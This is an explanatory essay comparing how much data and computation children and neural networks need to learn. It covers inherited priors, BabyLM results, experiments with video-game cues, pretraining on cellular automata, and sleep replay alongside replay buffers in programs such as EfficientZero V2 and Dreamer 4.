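Byrnes's criterion seems sound, but it doesn't make everything a baby inherits comparable to code. A rule for changing synapses might be simple enough to write down. But a readiness to recognize faces or pick out speech sounds may be complicated and quick to run, which by his reasoning would make it a good candidate for automated training. Each analogy may describe a different part of what a baby inherits.

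### Few bits, long searches

Priors that fit in 750 megabytes may still take a lot of computation to rebuild, because the length of an answer doesn't determine how long it takes to find. A random 100-bit password fits in 13 bytes, but guessing it takes about 6e29 attempts on average if the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". If the feedback also showed which bits were correct, two attempts would be enough.

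Cotra's genome anchor shows the same thing on a larger scale. It assumes a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5e8, that performs 1e16 FLOP/s. The model has to acquire an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly, and judging each attempt takes around five years of experience, or 1.6e8 seconds. Her median is about 3e33 FLOP, which implies roughly two billion attempts:

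1e16 FLOP/s × 1.6e8 s × 2e9 ≈ 3e33 FLOP.

That is 3 billion times the computation of a childhood, for something that would fit on a compact disc or two.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a compact model. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary networks, and nobody knew whether gradient descent could search that kind of space. She also applied the same reasoning to mice, whose genomes are about as long as ours. A mouse-like model that performs 1e11 FLOP/s and needs an hour of experience per attempt would have cost only about $2 million to train. Yet in 2020 no model could learn a complex new game within minutes, despite various attempts, and she took this as substantial evidence against the anchor. It is weaker evidence about later methods than about those of 2020.

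We can infer more from the genome's size about inherited knowledge than about inherited ways of learning. Whatever babies are born knowing about faces, objects and language has to fit into 6e9 bits along with everything else the genome encodes. A network that learned just one relevant bit per token could learn all of it from 6 billion tokens, or 2% of GPT-3's training text. Learning what babies inherit should therefore add little to a large training run, provided the data contain it. A better way of learning might take up even less of the genome, but finding it could require anything from one researcher's good idea to a search on the scale of the genome anchor.

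## What inherited priors are worth in experiments

Children learn to talk from far less language than a large language model trains on. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child has heard between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, extrapolating from measurements of younger children. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower range of 10 to 100 million words for human learners. Leading models train on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, according to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026).

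| Words a child hears | Ratio for a model trained on 1e13 tokens | Ratio for a model trained on 1e14 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 |

These ratios are slightly too high, because a token is often only part of a word. They also compare learners with different abilities. A leading model can write code and discuss tax law in a dozen languages, which no 13-year-old can do, so some of the extra text went into knowledge the child doesn't have.

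Griffiths and colleagues argue that models need so much text because they lack the inductive biases, or priors, that people have. Researchers have tested two predictions that follow from this claim. People should learn much more slowly when their priors are taken away, and networks should need far less data when they are given priors.

### Does a child's other experience close the gap?

Children learn the word "cup" by hearing it while they see, hold and drink from one, so a fair comparison might count all of that as data.

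In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child receives about 1.15e15 bytes of visual data by age four. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second per fibre and 16,000 waking hours. Text of 1e13 tokens takes up about 2e13 bytes, so on this estimate a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as a language model trained on it.

LeCun's rate for each fibre is probably too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second for each human fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so a second eye might add only 20% to the information from the first. With a million fibres per eye and 2e8 waking seconds by age 12:

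1e6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 2e8 s = 2.4e15 bits.

A current text collection of 4e13 tokens contains about 1.6e14 bits, assuming four characters per token and one bit per character. The child's visual data is still 15 times larger, but much of it is repetitive because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next.

Byrnes, who argued for a very low multiplier, objects that people born blind are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at things that directly require sight. He says the same of deafblind people. He estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory, though he says these figures are rough and he hadn't double-checked them.

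If vision supplies 99% of the data, a blind 12-year-old has received about 2.4e13 bits through the other senses, about a seventh of the information in the text collection. A deafblind child has received about 1.2e13 bits. If the child's advantage came from the amount of sensory data, blindness should severely impair intellectual development, and it doesn't. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also have to include the images that leading models train on.

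In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern makes a similar argument but concedes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks. Their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal. The concession matters here because language is what the word counts compare.

The argument also doesn't rule out that a modest amount of physical experience is important. A deafblind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people. That could be enough to learn what a cup is before learning the word, and the extra detail from sight might add little. So the other senses may explain part of the gap in words, but probably not because they supply so many bits.

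Experience also gives people a head start on new tasks. In an online discussion of sample efficiency, Samuel Knoche describes learning to drive as a small adjustment after roughly two decades of training. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with the data that self-driving cars need. But he points out that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of general experience. Training an algorithm this way would be a fair test, but it wouldn't separate inherited priors from learned ones.

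### Taking cues away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on priors by removing visual cues from a computer game. The player has to pick up a key and reach a door, using platforms and ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without being told the goal. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

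| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading appearances, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same confusing background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
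| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the main visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first. With all the main cues hidden, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. If mostly slower players gave up, the true average is above 20 minutes.

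Dubey and colleagues checked whether hiding cues made the game harder for any learner, whatever its priors. They used a reinforcement learning program, which tries actions and repeats those that lead to reward. It couldn't solve the full game, so they gave it smaller versions. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network had a built-in prior about visual similarity.

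In one of these smaller games, people needed about 3,000 actions to finish, or 6,500 when the graphics gave no clues. The program needed about 4 million either way. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the full game, they would have needed about 33,000 actions, and the program would still have needed about 120 times as many. The rest of the gap may not come from a better learning algorithm, because people kept many other priors, such as that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that games usually have a goal. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

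The people may also have used more computation than the program did. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 6e16 FLOP in a minute of play. The program took 4 million actions, so it would have needed 15 billion FLOP per action to use as much, and networks for simple games usually used far less than that in 2018. So priors made people about a thousand times more sample-efficient in this game, but not necessarily more compute-efficient.

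The experiment also mixes inherited priors with learned ones. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues list the ages at which babies show the relevant abilities:

- By 2 months, they have a primitive idea of objects as connected wholes that move together.
- At 3 to 5 months, they start to group things by similarity.
- At about 18 months, they can tell a step they can walk down from a cliff.
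- At 18 to 24 months, they recognize individual objects quickly and accurately.

The priors that appear earliest in infants were also the most important in the game. This is some evidence that inheritance matters, since a two-month-old has had little time to learn, although it has already spent millions of seconds looking at things.

The brain's lifetime total already includes the computation for learned priors, but not for inherited ones. The elevenfold slowdown is therefore an upper estimate of how much the inherited part of these visual cues helps in this game.

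Priors save time only when they match the environment. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess and hid rewards elsewhere on the screen. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving networks a child's words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition now in its fourth round, limits networks to about as many words as a child hears. One track allows 100 million words and another allows 10 million. The text includes transcripts of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

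Its main grammar test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and measures how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round, trained on 100 million words, did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model, Llama. So networks don't need trillions of words, or a human baby's priors, to learn most of the grammar on this test.

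The same models do worse on other abilities. They fell short of both people and the large Llama model on a set of language-understanding tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also cite a test of conversational skills, such as noticing when a reply is irrelevant, on which models trained on 100 million words scored well below children.

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't do it reliably. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that make it possible developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The 2025 rules allowed a model to process at most 1 billion words, including repeats. Children can learn a new word from a few examples, so a network that reads only as much as a child may not develop one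 of the abilities that make a child an efficient learner.

Progress has also been slow. In the 2025 round, the best new entry in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while the previous year's winning design scored up to 63.0. The best score in the 10-million-word track was 58.3, so a tenfold cut in text lowered the best score by less than five points.

The fourth round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Entrants still report only small gains in the older tracks. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lets the network learn how to divide words into pieces, which raised the grammar score from 74.7% for the standard model to 78.2%. Its best model scored 22.3% on a test of tracking which objects are in which boxes, where guessing scores 20%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports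 that the best English grammar score on the new track's leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75%.

Adding images to the training text hasn't helped yet. The track that combines the two began in the 2024 round, and no entry in 2024 or 2025 beat the organizers' own models. This is weak evidence about whether sight helps children, because the track had only one entry in 2025 and the organizers think the way they supplied the images may have limited the models' performance.

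Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on video from a camera worn on one child's head, together with the words people said nearby, and it learned to match many common words to pictures. Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on similar video without words, and these learned to recognize many kinds of object without strong built-in assumptions about them. Newborn chicks allow a tighter comparison, because researchers can control everything a chick sees after it hatches. Networks trained on simulations of a chick's visual experience can also learn to recognize an object from new angles. These experiments suggest that basic object recognition needs neither elaborate inherited knowledge nor vast amounts of data. They don't show that networks need as little computation as an animal, because a network can go through the same video many times.

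BabyLM has the same limitation as a guide to the multiplier. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that its rules limit words and passes through the text but not FLOP. The 2025 version of the winning design had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which by the 6ND rule is

6 × 1.2e8 × 1.6e9 ≈ 1.2e18 FLOP.

That is about a millionth of the computation a brain performs while growing up. The model is far less capable than a person, so, as with GPT-3, this ratio isn't a multiplier. Because the model used so little computation, its weaker performance also doesn't show that networks learn less per FLOP than children do. More computation might not have helped much, since Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between FLOP and scores in the two text-only tracks of the 2025 round.

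### Learning from a teacher

Children also get feedback, and Mayer Martins and colleagues tested whether feedback could replace some of the text a language model trains on. A small model with the GPT-2 design wrote stories, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave each one up to three points for readability, three for coherence and three for creativity. Training then adjusted the small model's parameters to raise its scores. The model wrote 331,200 stories during this stage but took in only about 1 million words.

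The feedback improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training would have, but the improvement was narrow. Accuracy on tracking objects rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, language understanding fell slightly, and most other scores hardly changed. A model trained on only 20 million words beforehand still scored almost zero after the feedback, so the method works only for a model that has already learned a good deal.

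This reduces the number of words 410-fold but probably doesn't reduce computation. The small model has about 124 million parameters, so training it on 410 million more words, or about 530 million tokens, would have taken 4e17 FLOP. The teacher has 8 billion parameters and uses about 1.6e10 FLOP per token. If each story and its marking instructions came to 200 tokens, marking all the stories took about 1e18 FLOP.

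Training the teacher also took around 7e23 FLOP, if it read 15 trillion tokens. Adding this to the student's total would be unfair, since the brain's lifetime figure leaves out the computation in the child's parents' brains. But the student had access to judgments that came from trillions of words, so the 410-fold figure doesn't show what a network could achieve with 100 million words alone.

### Installing priors before training

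A network can acquire a prior by training on something simpler first. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on sequences from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule about each cell's neighbours. The sequences contained no words or facts, and each followed a different random rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the earlier steps to predict the next step.

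After training on about 160 million tokens from the automata, the network was trained on web text, mathematics or computer code. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from random weights, and its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, was up to 6% lower. The automata also worked better as preparation than ten times as many tokens of web text. When Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, most of the benefit disappeared. So the network had probably learned a general way to infer rules from the preceding tokens.

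A prior this general might fit in a genome. It also saves computation, since faster learning means fewer steps in the main run, and 160 million tokens add little to a long run.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of preparations (piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata and protein sequences) on a small model that then learned English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best preparations, the model reached the same loss using about 60% of the tokens, including those used for preparation, so computation should also fall by about 40%.

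But the lower loss didn't reliably improve scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, where every preparation without language had an average effect close to zero. The most promising kind of cellular automaton raised scores by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Extra English text raised them by 1.2 to 1.3 points and lowered the loss more than any other preparation did. Even random numbers lowered the loss slightly, so some of the benefit may come from better-scaled starting weights rather than useful structure.

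The two studies differ on whether automata are better preparation than more text. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues' networks were later trained on plenty of web text anyway, whereas the small model had much less text to train on, so it learned things from extra English that it wouldn't otherwise have learned. For the multiplier, Veitsman and colleagues' test results matter more than the loss, because the multiplier compares learners of equal ability.

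A third method, meta-learning, finds starting weights that let a network learn new tasks quickly, using an outer loop like the one Grimmer described. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used it to give networks a prior over artificial languages. Griffiths and colleagues report that such a network can learn a new formal language from a few examples, an ability people used to think required explicit symbols and rules. As with simulated evolution, this saves computation overall only if the network later learns enough new things to offset the computation used in the search.

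People can also write the priors by hand. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned simple video games after nearly as little play as people need. This supports Dubey and colleagues' view that such priors explain much of the human advantage in games. But the program was not an ordinary neural network, and writing down everything a learner should assume about the whole world is much harder.

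### A prior that could be large enough

All of these gains look small compared with the gap in the number of words. If each new prior made learning 1.6 times more efficient and the gains multiplied, it would take about 25 priors to reach a factor of 100,000.

Korchinski and colleagues describe one change that could, in theory, do it alone. Their theory uses an artificial language with hidden levels, loosely like a sentence made of phrases, which are made of words. A symbol at the top expands into a short group of symbols, each of which expands into another group, and so on for L rounds. Each symbol can expand in m ways, and the learner sees only the bottom row.

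The learner can discover the hidden symbols by noticing which groups appear in the same contexts. If it always predicts visible tokens, as a language model does, the clues to higher levels pass through more and more expansions, and each one multiplies the number of examples needed by m. If it predicts its own hidden symbols instead, each level is as easy to learn as the first. With v symbols at each level, the numbers of examples are roughly

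predicting tokens: v × m^(L+1)

predicting hidden symbols: v × m^3.

The second method therefore needs m^(L−2) times fewer examples. With 10 possible expansions and seven levels, that is a factor of 100,000. In simulations with four and five levels, the number of examples grew with m about as the theory predicts.

An instruction to predict one's own internal representations is short enough to fit in a genome. It could also save nearly as much computation as data, provided it doesn't add much computation per example. Korchinski and colleagues cite other work in which this kind of prediction improves data efficiency, but the exponential saving has so far been shown only for artificial grammars in which, unlike in real languages, every sentence has the same branching pattern.

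| Source of the gain | Reduction in data | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Main visual cues, for people in a game | about 11 times (in playing time) | about 11 times, for learned and inherited priors together |
| Feedback from a larger model | 410 times, for storytelling only | probably none |
| Cellular automata before text | 1.4 to 1.6 times | about the same |
| Music or artificial grammars before text | up to about 1.7 times for equal loss | about the same, with no reliable gain on other tests |
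| Predicting hidden symbols | 100,000 times in the example above | possibly similar, but unmeasured |

The largest savings that researchers have measured in networks aren't in computation, and the savings in computation are small. If a machine had a multiplier of 1,000, learning 1.6 times faster would lower it to 625. Better priors could save much more, but they would have to be of a kind that nobody has yet built into a network that learns real language. Otherwise, most of the gap in words must have other causes. One candidate is that a brain has far more synapses than a language model has parameters.

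## Replay, sleep and imagined experience

Children may need so little language partly because a brain can learn from the same experience more than once. Hours after a child hears a sentence, the child's neurons may repeat some of the activity it caused, during sleep. Engineers do something similar when they reuse stored data to train a network. Each repetition adds to the network's FLOP count, whereas the brain's lifetime total of computation already includes the time it spends on replay.

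### How new learning erases old learning

Replay matters partly because networks forget. Suppose a single artificial neuron has to learn which animals can fly. One input is 1 if the animal is a bird, and the other is 1 if it has a light body. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get its answer, which should be 1 if the animal can fly and 0 if it can't. Both weights start at zero, and each lesson changes them by the smallest amount that corrects the answer.

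A robin is a light bird, so both inputs are 1, and one lesson raises both weights to 0.5. A penguin is a heavy bird, so only the "bird" input is 1.

| Lesson | Weight for "bird" | Weight for "light" | Answer for robin (should be 1) | Answer for penguin (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robin again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Penguin again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

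The penguin lesson halves the answer for the robin, although the neuron could get both animals right with weights of 0 and 1. Alternating between the two lessons gradually moves the weights toward those values. After six lessons on each animal, the answer for the robin stays above 0.98 even right after a penguin lesson. That takes 12 lessons instead of two, so remembering both facts takes six times as much computation as learning each once.

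McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989. Their network learned to add one to other numbers, then lost that ability when it learned to add two. Researchers call this problem catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

### A fast store and a slow learner

People can learn that penguins don't fly without forgetting that robins do. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids overwriting old knowledge by dividing learning between two systems.

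The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, can store an experience after a single exposure. It represents similar events with very different patterns of activity, each involving few neurons, so storing one event hardly disturbs the others. The cortex represents similar things with overlapping patterns, much as the robin and the penguin share the "bird" input. Because of this overlap, learning about robins carries over to a bird never seen before, but new learning can also interfere with old. The cortex therefore has to learn in small steps from a mixture of old and new examples. In the theory, the hippocampus provides much of that mixture by reactivating stored experiences, so the cortex receives old and new examples interleaved even when they don't occur that way in daily life.

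The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953, a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he remembered much of his childhood. Researchers still disagree about whether vivid memories of particular events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in *What Learning Systems Do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), arguing that replay can favor surprising or rewarding experiences instead of replaying everything equally often. They also accepted that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. For example, rats that had learned where to find several flavors of food in an arena could learn the location of a new flavor in a single trial.

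### Replay in rats and people

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, known as place cells, fire only when the rat is in a particular spot. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found that cells that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, more than they had during sleep before the exploration. Lee and Wilson (2002) showed that cells that had fired one after another as a rat ran along a track repeated the sequence during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage. The repeats came in bursts of about 100 milliseconds, around 20 times faster than the original run.

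The compression varies with brain region and sleep stage. Euston and colleagues (2007) found that replay in the rat's prefrontal cortex ran 6 to 7 times faster than the original experience. Louie and Wilson (2001) found hippocampal replay at close to the original speed during REM sleep, the stage when people have their most vivid dreams.

Most of the fast replay in the hippocampus occurs during ripples, which are brief bursts of rapid electrical activity. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) trained rats to find food in three arms of an eight-armed maze, then interrupted their ripples with electrical pulses while the rats rested and slept. These rats learned the maze less well than rats that received pulses between ripples. Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) instead made ripples last longer, and the rats' memory improved. So ripples help memory, but a pulse disrupts everything that happens during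 a ripple, not just the replay.

Researchers can't easily interrupt ripples in healthy people, but they can try to trigger replay. Rasch and colleagues (2007) had volunteers learn the positions of matching cards while smelling roses. When the researchers released the smell again during slow-wave sleep, the volunteers remembered 97% of what they had learned, compared with 86% without it. The smell didn't help during REM sleep or while they were awake. Hu and colleagues (2020) reviewed 91 experiments of this type and found a smaller average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations.

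Human replay may also rearrange experience. Liu and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for unscrambling a sequence of pictures, then showed them the pictures in scrambled order. Their brain activity during rest suggested that they replayed the pictures in the correct order, which they had never seen, about 40 to 50 milliseconds apart.

These studies test memory for mazes, card positions and short sequences. They are good evidence that replay helps an animal keep what it has learned, but nobody has measured how much more experience a child would need without replay.

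### Who has already paid for sleep

The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP is the brain's rate multiplied by all 1e9 seconds, including those spent asleep. If a person sleeps for a third of that time, about 3.3e23 FLOP of the total occurs during sleep. Replay therefore lets the brain learn more from each experience without adding to its total computation. A brain that never replayed anything would have the same lifetime total but would presumably know less.

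The brain's total should include sleep, because the work the brain does at night is part of how it learns. Counting only waking hours would lower the total to 6.7e23 FLOP, and the multiplier for a machine that needed 1e27 FLOP would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

The compression doesn't save computation either. Carlsmith's estimate counts spikes, so a replay with as many spikes as the original experience takes the same number of operations, even though it lasts a twentieth as long. It would take fewer only if each cell fired fewer times in the replay.

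A night also has room for only a limited number of replays. Suppose, for illustration, that the hippocampus produces one 100-millisecond replay every two seconds during two hours of deep sleep. At 20-fold compression, each replay covers two seconds of experience, so the night's 3,600 replays would cover two hours, or an eighth of a 16-hour day. The brain could instead replay the two most important minutes 60 times, but it couldn't replay the whole day that often.

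Byrnes raises a related objection to counting replay as extra data. People who are playing chess in their heads or going over yesterday's events aren't paying attention to what is in front of them, so replay takes the place of new input. His example is AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself over its full training run, more than it needed to match human champions. If researchers later showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator and could imagine the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million.

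Byrnes is right about the multiplier, because an imagined game takes computation just as a real one does. His point about lost input is weaker for fast replay, because a 100-millisecond ripple displaces very little experience and may repeat two seconds of it. In the same discussion, a reader suggested that people might unconsciously run mental simulations orders of magnitude faster than real time, but Byrnes didn't find this plausible. The rat recordings show replay one order of magnitude faster than real time, but only for short stretches of familiar routes, so they don't show that a brain can invent thousands of chess games overnight.

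### Replay buffers

A program that learns a video game from one frame at a time may spend a minute in one room, see thousands of nearly identical frames, and forget how to play in the other rooms. DeepMind's DQN, a 2015 program that learned Atari games, kept its most recent million frames in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it. Kumaran and colleagues compared this buffer to the hippocampus.

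A buffer also lets the program learn more from each moment of play. The updates-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates the program makes for each new step in the game. Suppose a program needs a million game steps when it makes one update per step, but only half a million when it makes four. It then makes two million updates instead of one million, so it uses twice the computation to learn from half the data. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that for one family of reinforcement learning methods, the trade-off between data and computation follows a regular curve. Researchers can measure this curve in small experiments and use it to predict how much more computation a program would need if it had less data.

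A larger network can reduce the need for data too. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) therefore treats model size and the updates-to-data ratio as two uses for the same computing budget. Extra updates must run one after another, so they slow training but need little extra memory.

### Two hours of Atari

Old data becomes less useful as a program improves, because an earlier, weaker version of the program chose the stored moves. One remedy is to learn a model of the game and use it to reconsider old positions. The program in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns to predict what each action will lead to and how much reward it will bring. Before it moves, it tries several actions in its model and follows the most promising ones further. When it replays an old position, it searches again with its current, better model and learns from the new result.

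Wang and colleagues tested the program on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games. In Asterix it scored 61,810, compared with 8,503 for the human. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to work out what to look for, it scored about 100, compared with 69,571 for the human. It scored 0 in Freeway.

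So in many games the program learns about as much from two hours of play as a person would, or more. It does this by using those two hours very intensively. It makes one update for each of its 100,000 steps, and every update uses 256 stored positions, so it replays each step about 256 times on average. Each search in an Atari game involves 16 imagined steps. If the program searches once for every replayed position, it takes

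256 × 16 = 4,096

imagined steps for each real one. Over the whole training run that is about 410 million steps, or ten months of play at the speed of the game.

Programs can improve by means other than more replay. BBF, a rival program, has a larger network than EfficientZero V2 and replays its data more often, but its median score was only 0.92. The fresh searches seem to matter a great deal in some games. Without them, EfficientZero V2's score in Asterix fell to about 26,000. Wang and colleagues also found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other methods shrank when all of them had more data, as expected if its main advantage is learning more from each step.

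This extra work is still tiny compared with a brain's computation. On a task with a simulated walking figure, one of the program's searches takes 4.7e7 FLOP. Repeating it 256 times for each real step takes 1.2e10 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in 12 microseconds. The network has just 1.3 million parameters and can only control that figure, so the comparison doesn't imply a multiplier far below 1.

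A larger network would make the same habits expensive. Suppose a network takes 1e15 FLOP to process each second of experience, as a brain does, and learns from 1e9 seconds. Training on something takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, so 256 replays would take

1e15 × 1e9 × 256 × 3 ≈ 7.7e26 FLOP.

That is a multiplier of about 770, before adding any searches. With 16 imagined steps per replay, it would be nearly 5,000. A machine could match a person's sample efficiency and still end up close to Cotra's median of 1,000. Nobody knows whether a network of that size would need so many replays, and it might well need far fewer.

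### Learning Minecraft from recordings

A program with a good enough model of the world can practice in that model without acting in the real one. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, a program that learned to play Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its goal was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, starting from nothing and making a series of better tools along the way.

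Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practiced within its own predictions. Starting from recorded scenes, it predicted what would happen if it acted differently and adjusted its choices to earn more predicted reward.

After imagined practice, the program found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games. It never found one without the practice. The practice had a clearer effect on an earlier goal, raising the share of games in which the program made an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%.

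| Program | Hours of play it learned from | Practice in the real game? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, with reinforcement learning | 2,500 recorded, 270,000 from the web and 194,000 of its own | Yes |
| Dreamer 3 | 1,400 of its own | Yes, with simplified controls |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 recorded | No |

All three programs found diamonds. Dreamer 3, the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), used the least data, but it could craft an item with a single command and read its inventory directly, while Dreamer 4 saw only the screen. The version of VPT that, like Dreamer 4, learned without practicing in the game had 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4 but never made even a wooden pickaxe reliably.

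Dreamer 4 learned mostly from watching video. When Hafner and colleagues gave it the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions of what an action would do still improved at least 85% as much as they did with all the actions. This makes it more plausible that a child learns a lot about the physical world by looking, and then needs relatively little practice to connect that knowledge to their own movements.

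Detailed imagined experience takes a lot of computation. The part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the future has 1.6 billion parameters, represents each frame with 256 tokens, and runs four times per frame. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that is about 3.3e12 FLOP per frame, or 6.6e13 FLOP per second of imagined play at 20 frames per second. This is about a fifteenth of the central estimate for the brain's rate, even though the simulated world is made of blocks and the model's context covers only 9.6 seconds. The predictions also contain errors, such as inventory items changing for no reason, and practicing with these errors can teach bad habits.

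Knoche concludes from work like this that machines could learn from far less experience, but mostly by doing more computation on each piece of it. He accepts that some methods save both experience and computation, such as training on cellular automata before text, but expects researchers to use up the easy gains. His argument fits the evidence from EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4. It doesn't rule out the undiscovered algorithm Byrnes expects, which would save far more of both.

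Developers of language models, by contrast, have usually preferred new text to extra computation on old text because text has been plentiful, even though repeating the data a few times works almost as well. The large amount of text these models are trained on therefore partly reflects how easy it was to get.

### Adding to a trained language model

A person who reads the news doesn't have to relearn how to read. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with language models, whose parameters stop changing after one long training run. Further training damages what the models learned earlier, whereas people consolidate new memories during sleep with little harm to older ones.

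The safest way to add knowledge to a model is to train a new one on everything. Suppose a model has 1e11 parameters and trained on 1e13 tokens, and its developer now has 1e8 tokens of new text. The 6ND rule gives the computation for each option:

| Method | Tokens processed | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Train again from scratch on old and new text | about 1e13 | about 6e24 FLOP |
| Continue training on the new text alone | 1e8 | 6e19 FLOP |
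| Continue training on the new text and an equal amount of old text | 2e8 | 1.2e20 FLOP |

Replaying as much old text as new doubles the computation for an update, but the update still takes only 1/50,000 of the computation needed to retrain the model from scratch. A developer could make one update every day for a year and use less than 1% of the original training computation. So the computation needed to keep a model up to date depends almost entirely on whether updating with replay works.

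Replay works very well in small models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and then do a kind of modular addition. Ordinary training on each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones, but training with replay preserved it completely.

Before each new task, Marek and colleagues had the model generate examples of the tasks it already knew, instead of retrieving stored ones, and mixed these into the next stage of training. Self-generated text also worked as well as the original training text in a model with 205 million parameters, and it nearly eliminated forgetting when a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama learned a language for designing computer chips. In the example above, generating 1e8 tokens of replay would add only 2e19 FLOP. A brain might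 do something similar with memories that no longer depend on the hippocampus, though these experiments can't show that it does.

Replay can even save computation. Marek and colleagues could also reduce forgetting by taking smaller training steps, but halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With replay, the model could take large steps without forgetting much.

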